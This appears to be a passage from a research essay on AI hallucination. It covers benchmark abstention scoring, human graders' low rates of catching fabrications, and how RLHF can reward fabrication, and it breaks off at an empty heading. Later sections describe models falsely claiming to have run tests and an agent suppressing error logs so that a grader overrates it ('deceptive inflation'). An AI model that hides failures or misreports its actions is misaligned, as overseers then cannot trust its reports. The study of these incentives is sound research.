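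The table gives recent hallucination rates. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. The GPT figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figures for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The other two figures are on the benchmark's page.

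| Model | Effort setting | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | Maximum | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Medium | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) gives a lower figure for Carbon than the 11% above, probably because it refers to the medium setting. The article also wrongly describes the model as hallucinating 4.2% of the time, when the rate covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly. Voss puts Carbon among the models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, so it hallucinated on at most about 2.3% of the whole test.

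Under this definition, a model can have both high accuracy and a high hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, 79%, and a net score of 67, so it gets about 12% of the questions wrong (79 minus 67) and leaves about 9% without a full answer. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or roughly 57%. A weaker model that got 30% right, got 35% wrong and abstained on 35% would have a lower hallucination rate, 50%, but would give almost three times as many wrong answers. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy and a hallucination rate of 59%.

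The hallucination rate can even rise when a model improves. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, gets 25 wrong and abstains on 25, its rate is 25/50, or 50%. If it then learns the answers to five of the questions it used to leave blank, its rate rises to 25/45, or about 56%, although it makes no new errors. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, 8%, with only 1.7 billion parameters. Because the rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, someone who wants to know how often a model will be wrong needs the share of all questions it gets wrong.

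### Abstention in a headline score

Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into an overall ranking, the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* assigns 10% of the index to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and another 5% to one minus the hallucination rate. The model with 50 right answers, 25 wrong ones and 25 abstentions gets 5 points for accuracy and 2.5 for its hallucination rate. If it guesses on ten of the questions it left blank, with an even chance of getting each one right, its accuracy rises to 55% but its hallucination rate rises to 67%, and its total falls from 7.5 to about 7.2 points. With a 90% chance on each of the ten, the total would rise to about 7.7. The index therefore discourages weak guesses on this test, while accuracy alone would reward them. The index also includes HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam that still gives no credit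 for abstaining.

Hallucinating less can now raise a model's rank. In November, Carbon scored 60 on the index and Opus 5.5 scored 59. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, compared with 50% for Opus 5.5, and that difference gave Carbon about two points, more than its lead. In September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credited that model's gains partly to fewer hallucinations.

### How much the benchmarks decide

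Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely mention a penalty for errors when they ask a chatbot a question. A model could therefore do well on open-rubric tests and still guess in ordinary use. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining when told that only correct answers counted, so a model's behaviour under a stated rule may reveal little about its behaviour without one. A benchmark can instead deduct points without announcing it, but its designers must then choose one penalty for all errors, and the scores will favour models whose caution happens to match that penalty.

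Following an open rubric's stated penalty is also easier than judging how much harm a wrong answer would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented capacity limit for a lift. A test with unstated penalties suited to each question could measure whether the model makes this judgement itself, although someone would first have to assign numbers to very different harms. Kalai and colleagues' scoring also has no category for a hedged reply such as "I would guess 1987", which is often the most useful answer. These are good reasons not to rely only on open rubrics, but they do not weaken the case against scoring by accuracy alone.

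The differences between companies are harder to explain if benchmarks determine how models behave. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all compete on the same public leaderboards, yet their recent models have hallucination rates from 4% to 59%. OpenAI also released GPT-5-mini even though it scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA.

A single company's models can change quickly too. *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% in November 2025, against 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model still led AA-Omniscience with a net score of 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. These figures imply that it got about 54% of the questions right and 41% wrong, so it knew enough answers to offset its wrong guesses. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial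 Analysis Intelligence Index* put the next version's rate 38 percentage points lower, and Argon's is now 4%, though on a revised set of questions.

Some of that change may be a response to a benchmark. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis added a test of recalling facts without guessing to version 4.0 of its index. Gemini 3 Pro was still Google's leading model at the time. The timing fits that explanation, but Google may already have been working on the problem. The evidence supports the modest claim that accuracy scores push developers towards models that guess, but that developers can still choose otherwise.

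Developers also publish their own hallucination rates, which gives them a reason to lower those figures. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first reported a rate of 4.2% in its announcement and changed it to 2% a few hours later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The figure for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 12.2% to 9.4% at the same time. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of the available model's performance. Such rates can be compared with those from AA-Omniscience only if they use the same questions and denominator.

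Penalties for errors also depend on a grader that can find the errors, which is fairly easy with short factual answers and much harder with long documents. In Harvey LAB-AA, another test run by Artificial Analysis, models draft legal documents from case files. One language model lists possible hallucinations, and a second model confirms or dismisses them. A single serious hallucination, such as attributing to a source something it does not contain, reduces the task's score to zero. But a task also scores zero if the model abandons it or misses any required point. A model that cannot find a required fact therefore loses nothing on the headline score by inventing it, and may gain if the graders fail to detect the invention.

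## How often human graders miss fabricated content

In RLHF, human judgement replaces the answer key, so an invented detail lowers the model's reward only if the grader notices it. Researchers have seldom directly measured the share of fabrications that graders notice, called the detection rate. Most count all factual errors, or bugs in code, and a garbled fact may be easier or harder to spot than an invented one. Still, when graders work quickly and have no reference answer, they seem to miss most errors.

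### The grading task

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) includes the full instructions for a grading task like those used in RLHF. Crowd-workers saw a prompt and two responses from different models. The prompts asked for product descriptions, how-to guides and summaries of news articles. One group rated each response from 1 to 5 on "whatever criteria you think are important", and their instructions never mentioned accuracy. Another group checked each response for a list of errors, such as repetition, irrelevance and factual mistakes. Their instructions asked them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

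Judging by the pay, a typical worker rated a pair in less than a minute and a half, or checked it for seven to ten kinds of error in less than three minutes. That includes reading the prompt, which was sometimes a whole news article. Workers earned £0.30 a pair for ratings and £0.60 for the error list, and median earnings came to more than £13 an hour.

Hosking and colleagues then found that refusing a reasonable request, a category that would include most abstentions, lowered ratings the most. Factual errors that the other group had noticed lowered them much less. Workers who went through the error list before rating gave errors more weight.

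Some professional graders have far more time. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes reviewing one piece of code, and they could run it, consult reference manuals or decline the task.

### Confident wording

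Hosking and colleagues also tested whether tone affects how many errors people notice. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure, had crowd-workers mark the errors in the responses, and then checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out responses in which the model refused to answer.

| Tone requested | Responses with a factual error, according to crowd-workers | According to the researchers | Crowd-workers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
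|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The authoritative responses contained the most errors, and the crowd-workers marked the fewest in them. The last column only roughly indicates the detection rate. The researchers checked about 60 responses for each tone, so each of their rates is based on at most 15 faulty responses. The crowd figures also combine several workers' answers, mostly by majority, so a worker who spotted an error would often have been outvoted. But the pattern also held without the hidden instructions. The more assertive a response seemed to a separate group of workers, the fewer errors the crowd-workers marked in it.

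Assertive responses also got higher ratings for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. This could mean that a confident tone raises the rating, or that better responses tend to sound more confident.

Another check suggests that people judge facts partly by their general impression of a response. Hosking and colleagues showed some workers a response written for a different prompt and told them to judge facts independently of the request. The workers still marked more factual errors in these misplaced responses than in responses that matched their prompts. Graders may similarly miss a fabrication when it is fluent and fits the question.

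### One false detail among true ones

Errors are harder to find in long answers because most of the surrounding text is correct. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) studied 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, with an average of about eight sections per answer. The first annotators were medical professionals, students training for medical careers and AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole and then judged it section by section.

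GPT-5 then looked for errors in the same sections. When the annotators disagreed with one another or with GPT-5, the section went to general practitioners, who judged it from their medical knowledge, and to fact-checkers, who had to find published evidence. Of the 834 sections reviewed, the doctors agreed that 692 contained an error, and the fact-checkers agreed that 596 did.

An individual first-pass annotator missed about four in five errors, marking only 21% of what the doctors counted as errors and 20% of what the fact-checkers did. Before the review, there were only six sections in which every annotator had marked an error. However, the reviewers upheld most of the errors that annotators marked, with the doctors upholding 87% and the fact-checkers 75%.

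Some of the missed errors were serious. In 35% of their initial judgements, the doctors said the section contained a major error. Checking also took work, as doctors needed further research for 12% of their initial judgements and fact-checkers for 35% of theirs.

The measured miss rate could be too high, because the reviewers read comments from the annotators and GPT-5 before giving a final verdict. The doctors found an error in 65% of their initial judgements and in about 85% after reading the comments. Even if all of those later changes were mistaken, the annotators would still have missed roughly 70% of the errors. Reviewers judging the same section also disagreed, with two doctors reaching different verdicts 19% of the time and two fact-checkers 33% of the time. However, most errors that both the annotators and GPT-5 overlooked never reached the reviewers, which lowers the measured miss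 rate.

Graders who give a whole answer a single rating are likely to miss even more. Cecil and Freedman found only a modest correlation (−0.39) between an answer's overall rating and the share of its sections that contained errors. When an answer had one or two sections and every section contained an error, the most common rating was "fully accurate."

Expert annotators also missed errors in MedExpert, an existing set of annotated answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Doctors confirmed an error in 78% of the sections that GPT-5 flagged and in which the original annotators had marked no error. Some of these errors were minor or arguably outside the scope of the original annotation. But one was about how much bleeding is normal after amniocentesis, a test that takes fluid from around the fetus, and could harm a patient who relied on the answer.

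The size of a falsehood also affects whether people notice it. In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write a true answer, a subtly false one and a blatantly false one to each of 54 general questions. For one question, the true answer was "white", the subtly false version gave a "pale violet hue" and the blatantly false version "a brilliant shade of neon green". They then asked 419 untrained adults in the United States to rate the accuracy of 18 answers each. About half of the participants saw a warning beside every answer that it might contain inaccurate information.

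| Type of answer | Recognised as false, no warning | Recognised as false, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Subtly false | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| Blatantly false | 48.4% | 57.4% |

A reader guessing at random on the five-point scale would have recognised 40% of the false answers, because two of the five points counted as correct. Readers recognised a smaller share of the subtle falsehoods because they tended to believe what they read. The warning helped a little and did not significantly reduce their trust in true answers.

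Readers could also press a "like" button modelled on ChatGPT's. They liked 71% of the true answers, 52% of the subtly false ones and 34% of the blatantly false ones, and the warning made no significant difference. A company's paid graders could detect falsehoods at quite different rates, because these participants were more like ordinary users giving feedback than trained graders, and the researchers had prompted the model to write the falsehoods.

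### Unfamiliar subjects and persuasive answers

A grader comparing two answers doesn't need to find every error, but must still recognise which answer is right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. A user states the misconception and asks what the model thinks. One response argues for the misconception, and another corrects it. To make the false responses as convincing as possible, they generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

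The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the convincing falsehood above a bare correction 95% of the time. A bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", is a weak alternative because it explains nothing. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually scored it above the falsehood. But for the hardest misconceptions, which Sharma and colleagues defined as those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it still scored the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

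They also showed each pair, a convincing falsehood and a correction with an explanation, to five crowd-workers who had no internet access. The crowd-workers generally preferred the correction too, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They had difficulty because they were judging between two plausible arguments on a subject they did not know well, not because they held the misconception themselves.

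People give some weight to truth when they compare responses. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 earlier human comparisons, using GPT-4 to label the features of each response. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer a response if it was truthful, but also if it matched the user's beliefs. No single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6%.

Experienced graders may not know every detail of their field either. In the OpenAI experiment, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and others reviewed it without help. These reviewers caught substantially fewer of the inserted bugs than both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise code. McAleese and colleagues attributed this mainly to the reviewers making fewer comments, then to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries, and lastly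 to the difficulty of the bugs.

OpenAI deliberately made the bugs harder to catch than usual by asking the contractors who inserted them to check that a critic model missed each one at least once in three attempts. Human reviews of ordinary ChatGPT bugs were more often comprehensive, but an earlier grader had already caught all of those bugs. The human reviewers reported far fewer imaginary bugs than the models did.

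In another test, contractors from the same pool had to choose between a working and a faulty solution to a competition programming problem. They had 20 minutes and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder.

### Invented sources and unseen actions

Graders miss some fabrications because they aren't asked to look for them. Cecil and Freedman's guidelines told first-pass annotators that they didn't need to verify references, though they could mark any they already knew to be false. Reviewers later confirmed errors in some sections, and about a fifth of those sections had comments about citations. Some of the annotators' misses were therefore due to their instructions rather than carelessness. An invented reference can look exactly like a real one, so a grader who doesn't search for it is unlikely to notice.

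A model can also make false claims about its own actions, for example that it ran a set of tests and all of them passed. A grader who sees only the final response cannot check such a claim unless something else in the response contradicts it. If the false account is consistent, the detection rate may therefore be close to zero, however careful or knowledgeable the grader is.

A record of the model's actions lets graders check its claims, but it doesn't settle every case. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) compared human and language-model annotations of AI agents' work on industrial tasks. The two sets of annotations often agreed that a hallucination was present but disagreed about its type or location. The paper argues that two qualified reviewers could examine the same record and legitimately disagree about whether a claim was a fabrication or a faulty inference.

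Reading such records also takes time. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn that coding agents soon produce more code than people can thoroughly check.

### When graders do well

Graders are much more consistent when they are given the right answer. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators used verified answers and supporting evidence to judge responses from 17 models. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.94 to 0.98, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

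Graders can agree without catching errors. Cecil and Freedman's first-pass annotators gave the same verdict in about 85% of comparisons, mostly because neither annotator had marked an error. But when two people check a response against a verified answer and agree, they are probably right.

Checking text against a source is less reliable when the text is longer. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) re-examined summaries that earlier annotators had compared with the original documents. Of 500 summaries labelled as consistent with their source, 128 contained an error. The researchers first corrected the labels themselves, then used a language model to suggest errors they might have missed. After they checked its suggestions, the number of known errors rose from 1,627 to 2,131, so their own annotation had found at most about 76% of the errors. That is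 still far better than the roughly 20% that first-pass annotators found in the medical answers, although the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

Consulting sources may help graders catch errors more than professional qualifications do. Among Cecil and Freedman's first-pass annotators, the medical professionals caught a smaller share of the errors than the students and AI researchers did. Only the students and AI researchers were told to find at least one source to guide their judgements. The groups differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits the results from graders who had reference answers.

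### What this implies for AI companies

Outsiders usually don't know how much time a company's graders have, what their guidelines say or whether they open the references in an answer, so they can't infer a particular company's detection rate from these results. Graders who compare short answers with a verified key may catch nearly all fabrications, while graders who choose quickly between two long, confident answers may well miss most of them. Detection rates can also differ widely between tasks at the same company.

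The most direct evidence about a company's grading comes from OpenAI's check of its own training data. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on a large set of mostly non-code ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer with its critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer said the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers.

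The 24% covers only the "flawless" answers that CriticGPT had flagged, so it is not the share of all "flawless" answers that had serious problems. The 6% may include differences of opinion, and it leaves out any problem that both contractors missed. The problems were not necessarily fabrications. Still, hundreds of flawed answers had received the highest rating in data that OpenAI collected to train a commercial product.

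A company could estimate how often its graders catch fabrications by planting known ones among the answers it sends them, much as OpenAI did with bugs. It would need to plant several kinds, because a grader who catches a wrong date may still miss an invented citation or a false claim to have run a test.

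## How a missed fabrication becomes reward

Suppose a model cannot answer a question honestly except by saying "I don't know". Whether it does better by fabricating depends on how likely the grader is to notice. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. A fabrication earns 1 if the grader misses it and −C if the grader catches it. With a detection rate of d, fabricating earns on average

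(1 − d) × 1 − d × C = 1 − d(1 + C).

If "I don't know" earns h, fabricating pays better when

d < (1 − h)/(1 + C).

With h = 0.2 and C = 1, the break-even detection rate is 0.4. A grader who catches 30% of fabrications gives them 0.4 points on average, twice the 0.2 points for an honest "I don't know".

| Reward for "I don't know" (h) | Penalty for a caught fabrication (C) | Fabricating pays if the grader catches fewer than |
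|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 4 | 16% |

The annotators of medical answers who caught about one error in five would be careful enough only for the last row.

Some grading rules give credit for admitting ignorance. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reproduces a five-point honesty scale on which "I don't know" scores 3 and a confident but entirely wrong answer scores 1. If the grader catches a fraction d of fabrications and gives the rest the full 5 points, fabrications average 5 − 4d points, which is more than "I don't know" earns whenever the grader catches fewer than half.

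The formula doesn't include the chance that the content is true, so fabricating can increase expected reward even when the model is certain that the content is false. This can't happen with an accurate checker. When h = 0, fabricating increases expected reward if the grader misses more than C/(1 + C) of fabrications. The confidence threshold has the same formula, but it applies to the chance of being right rather than the chance of going unnoticed.

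A guess that might be true earns the point more often than an answer sure to be false, because it can succeed by being right or by being wrong and going uncaught. If it has a 30% chance of being right and the grader catches half of all false answers, it earns the point 30% + 70% × 50% = 65% of the time. With h = 0.2 and C = 1, the break-even rate is 60%, so guessing is worthwhile, but giving an answer sure to be false, which earns the point only 50% of the time, is not.

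A model that has the right answer gains nothing by fabricating, because the true answer also earns a reward of 1, without the risk of getting caught. The model has an incentive to fabricate when no honest response would please the grader as much, such as when the user wants a supporting quotation that doesn't exist, or asks whether tests passed that the model never ran.

Graders also catch some kinds of fabrication more often than others. Suppose a grader catches 60% of wrong dates, 20% of invented citations and none of the false claims about actions it can't see. With C = 1, the average rewards are −0.2, +0.6 and +1. If an honest answer gets 0.2, training would discourage wrong dates and encourage the other two. The remaining fabrications would then be harder to catch than those the model produced at the start, so a detection rate measured before training could overstate how many the grader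 catches afterward.

### From most comparisons to nearly every response

In RLHF, graders usually choose between two responses instead of awarding points. The reward model turns these choices into scores, commonly with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of response A beating response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

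If a fabricated answer beats the honest one in 70% of comparisons, the difference in reward is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Graders don't have to be especially careless for this to happen. Suppose they notice 25% of fabrications, and choose the fabricated answer 10% of the time when they notice and 90% of the time when they don't. They will then choose it 70% of the time overall.

A grader who only chooses between two responses can't apply the penalty C. If they spot an invented drug dose, they can only choose the other response, just as they would if the fault were a clumsy sentence. Whether training rewards the fabrication therefore depends on whether it wins more than half of its comparisons.

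Reinforcement learning then raises the policy's average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the model it started as. The penalty is a weight, β, multiplied by the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved. The policy that maximises this combined objective has a known form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β).

With β = 0.1, the odds of fabricating rather than answering honestly grow by a factor of e^(0.85/0.1). Without rounding, the factor is (7/3)^10, or about 4,800. The table shows the effect on a model that initially fabricates 1% of the time and otherwise answers honestly.

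| KL weight (β) | Factor by which the odds grow | Share of fabricated responses at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 5.4 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 69 | 41% |
| 0.1 | 4,800 | 98% |

The policy thus fabricates 98% of the time when 70% of graders prefer the fabrication. By the same arithmetic, the odds of fabricating shrink by a factor of 4,800 if the fabrication wins only 30% of comparisons, and grow only about sevenfold if it wins 55%.

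The calculation assumes that the reward model reproduces the graders' win rate exactly, that the policy chooses between only two responses, that nobody rescales the rewards, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training falls short of the optimum because developers run a limited number of updates. They often stop early, since outputs can get worse while the reward model's scores still rise. Many systems also rescale rewards, which changes the effective weight of the KL penalty. Comparisons in which graders caught a fabrication also counteract those in which they missed one. The policy can usually give other responses too, such as a partial answer that admits what is missing, and one of these may score higher than both the fabrication and a bare "I don't know".

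### What the reward model learns from missed fabrications

A missed fabrication can affect how the reward model scores other responses. The reward model learns from the text of the responses and the graders' verdicts, and nothing in the data marks which verdicts depended on a mistake. If confident answers usually win, it can learn to treat confidence as a sign of quality, then score millions of new responses that no person has read on that basis. Confidence is partly a valid sign, since people who know the answer do tend to state it plainly, but it becomes a problem when the reward model gives a wrong answer credit for its tone.

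In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this by adding confidence scores to responses from RewardBench, a public set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They picked the scores at random, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of the same response differed only in this score, the reward model ArmoRM consistently favoured the copy with the high score, even for the worse responses. When the worse response had the high score and the better one had the low score, ArmoRM chose the worse response much more often.

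Leng and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B against another reward model and measured its calibration error, the gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy. After ordinary training with PPO, calibration error fell in 9 of 12 tests, but the prompts in that training never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model had none to reward. When a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one, calibration error rose in 9 of the 12 tests. In a third run, they kept those prompts but first fine-tuned the reward model to prefer high confidence on good responses and low confidence on bad ones. The table gives the calibration error for the six tests in which the model answered without reasoning first.

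| Test | Before RLHF | Ordinary RLHF | Some prompts ask for confidence | Same prompts, corrected reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Science questions | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Common sense | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Counting objects | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

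The last two columns are the most useful comparison because the two runs used the same training prompts and differed only in the reward model. With the uncorrected reward model, the policy got 10.46% of the maths problems right and had a calibration error of 0.8954. Accuracy and calibration error therefore add up to exactly 1, as they would if the policy had given every answer the maximum confidence score. This is good evidence that a reward model's bias towards high confidence can pass to the policy, although it concerns numerical scores that users seldom request.

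Reward models treat ordinary hedging in a similar way. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) added the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to answers and gave them to five public reward models, including Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a standard leaderboard at the time. A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher with a hedge than without one, and a hedged right answer higher than any wrong one. The table shows how often each model did so on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and on PlausibleQA, which has plausible wrong answers.

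| Reward model | Prefers hedged wrong to plain wrong (MMLU) | Prefers hedged wrong to plain wrong (PlausibleQA) | Prefers hedged right to plain wrong (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2% | 8% | 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 6% | 24% | 56% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 3% | 6% | 31% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 28% | 63% | 57% |
| DeBERTa | 38% | 31% | 46% |

Every model preferred the wrong answer without the hedge, with one exception on PlausibleQA. When the right answer was hedged, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points, because they often preferred a wrong answer stated without a hedge.

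Reward models do not seem to need this bias to judge quality. Fein and colleagues found a direction in each model's internal activity that corresponded to hedging, and removed it. Skywork-Llama-8B then preferred the hedged wrong answer on MMLU 47% of the time instead of 2%, and the five models' average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%. The researchers did not train a chatbot with the corrected reward models, so their results do not show how much less it would fabricate.

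The evidence that reward models give detailed answers higher scores is weaker. When Fein and colleagues padded out correct maths solutions, the older DeBERTa model scored them above a wrong solution 84% of the time, up from 50% for the concise versions. But AllenAI-Llama-8B did so only 56% of the time, down from 81%, and the three Skywork models also penalised the longer text. The developers of these newer models had tried to remove a preference for length and seem to have overcorrected. Length is also only a rough measure of detail. An invented page number makes a claim more specific but adds hardly any words, and neither study tested whether it raises the score. Neither study compared a fabrication with "I don't know" either, so they do not measure the reward for abstaining.

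### Graders who see only part of the work

Some fabrications go unnoticed because the grader cannot see the facts that would expose them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyse this situation mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. Their grader sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and chooses the response with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats those choices as if the grader had seen everything, so it favours the policy that looks best to the grader, which may not be the best policy.

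Lang and colleagues call the amount by which the grader overrates an outcome the overestimation error, and the amount by which the grader underrates it the underestimation error. They use these to define two failures, each relative to the policy that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation occurs when a policy has a higher average overestimation error and also looks better to the grader.
- Overjustification occurs when a policy has a lower average underestimation error but a lower true value. It corrects the grader's doubts at a cost that is not worth paying.

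Neither definition requires the model to intend anything.

Their main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics chips. The grader sees only a log. The drivers are worth 1 point, and CUDA adds 10 if the installation succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages. A failure then loses one more point but leaves no trace in the log. The totals are 11 for a success, −4 for a visible failure, −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for stopping after the drivers.

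If only the drivers appear in the log, the grader cannot tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. A grader who thinks the two equally likely values this log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The table gives each policy's true average value and the value the grader assigns it, for two sets of circumstances.

| Policy | CUDA succeeds 50% of the time, grader 50% suspicious: true value | Value to the grader | CUDA succeeds 10% of the time, grader 90% suspicious: true value | Value to the grader |
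|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, show errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In the first case, the best policy is to try CUDA and show any errors, but RLHF selects a policy that hides them because it looks better to the grader. This is deceptive inflation. The grader is suspicious of the ambiguous log and marks it down, but still scores it at −2, compared with −4 for a visible failure. The incentive to hide failures would disappear only if the grader were more than 83% sure that such a log concealed one.

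Greater suspicion creates a different problem, called overjustification. In the second case, CUDA will probably fail, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But a grader who is 90% suspicious values the log from stopping there at −4.4, so RLHF selects a visible attempt at −2.5. The agent tries an installation that isn't worth trying, because a visible attempt rules out a hidden failure.

Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever RLHF selects a policy that looks better than the truly best policy but is worse. The difference between how good a policy looks and how good it is equals its average overestimation error minus its average underestimation error. This difference is larger for the selected policy than for the best one, so the selected policy must have a higher overestimation error, a lower underestimation error, or both.

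The theorem assumes that comparison data is unlimited, that what happened fully determines what the grader sees, and that the grader's beliefs stay fixed during training. A perfectly rational grader who knew exactly how the policy behaved would make no error on average, so graders who learn a model's habits may be harder to fool than the theory implies. In simulations of the example, the policy switched from hiding errors to showing them exactly where the theory predicted, but these simulations also used a formula in place of a human grader.

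Hiding an error message is an omission rather than a fabrication, and Lang and colleagues do not analyse an agent that gives its own account of the outcome. A false account could make the incentive much stronger. If the grader believed a false report that CUDA had installed correctly, a hidden failure would score 11 points, the same as a success, instead of −2. In a disputed 2024 experiment, Wen and colleagues investigated whether training on real graders produces such behaviour.

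### Calibration after RLHF

The best-known measurement of calibration before and after this kind of training comes from OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On a subset of MMLU, the model's calibration error rose from 0.007 after pretraining to 0.074 after post-training (the stages that follow pretraining, including RLHF). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites GPT-4 as evidence that such training can harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

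Reinforcement learning could have made the model overconfident even if graders had made no mistakes. OpenAI measured the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, and reinforcement learning tends to concentrate those probabilities whatever the graders prefer. Because the optimal policy multiplies each probability by e^(reward/β), an answer with a slightly higher reward can take nearly all the probability. In *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), the spread of a model's outputs narrowed steadily as it was trained against ArmoRM, the reward model in which Leng and colleagues found a bias. This kind of overconfidence can be fairly superficial. A simple correction worked for Kadavath and colleagues, and it would have failed if the model had lost the information about which answers were doubtful.

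The chat format contributes too. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that chat models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

A more recent study suggests that several stages of training add to the problem. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to successive versions of Tülu 3 8B. Tülu's preference stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The researchers counted an answer as confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

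| Training stage completed | Confident and right, of all questions | Confident and wrong, of all questions | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

No more than about 5% of the confident answers should have been wrong, and only the pretrained model met that standard. But every stage made the problem worse, including supervised fine-tuning, which uses no comparisons, and RLVR, which uses no human graders. Huang and colleagues' tables are inconsistent about whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy in the models they tested, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

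### Whether RLHF increases fabrication

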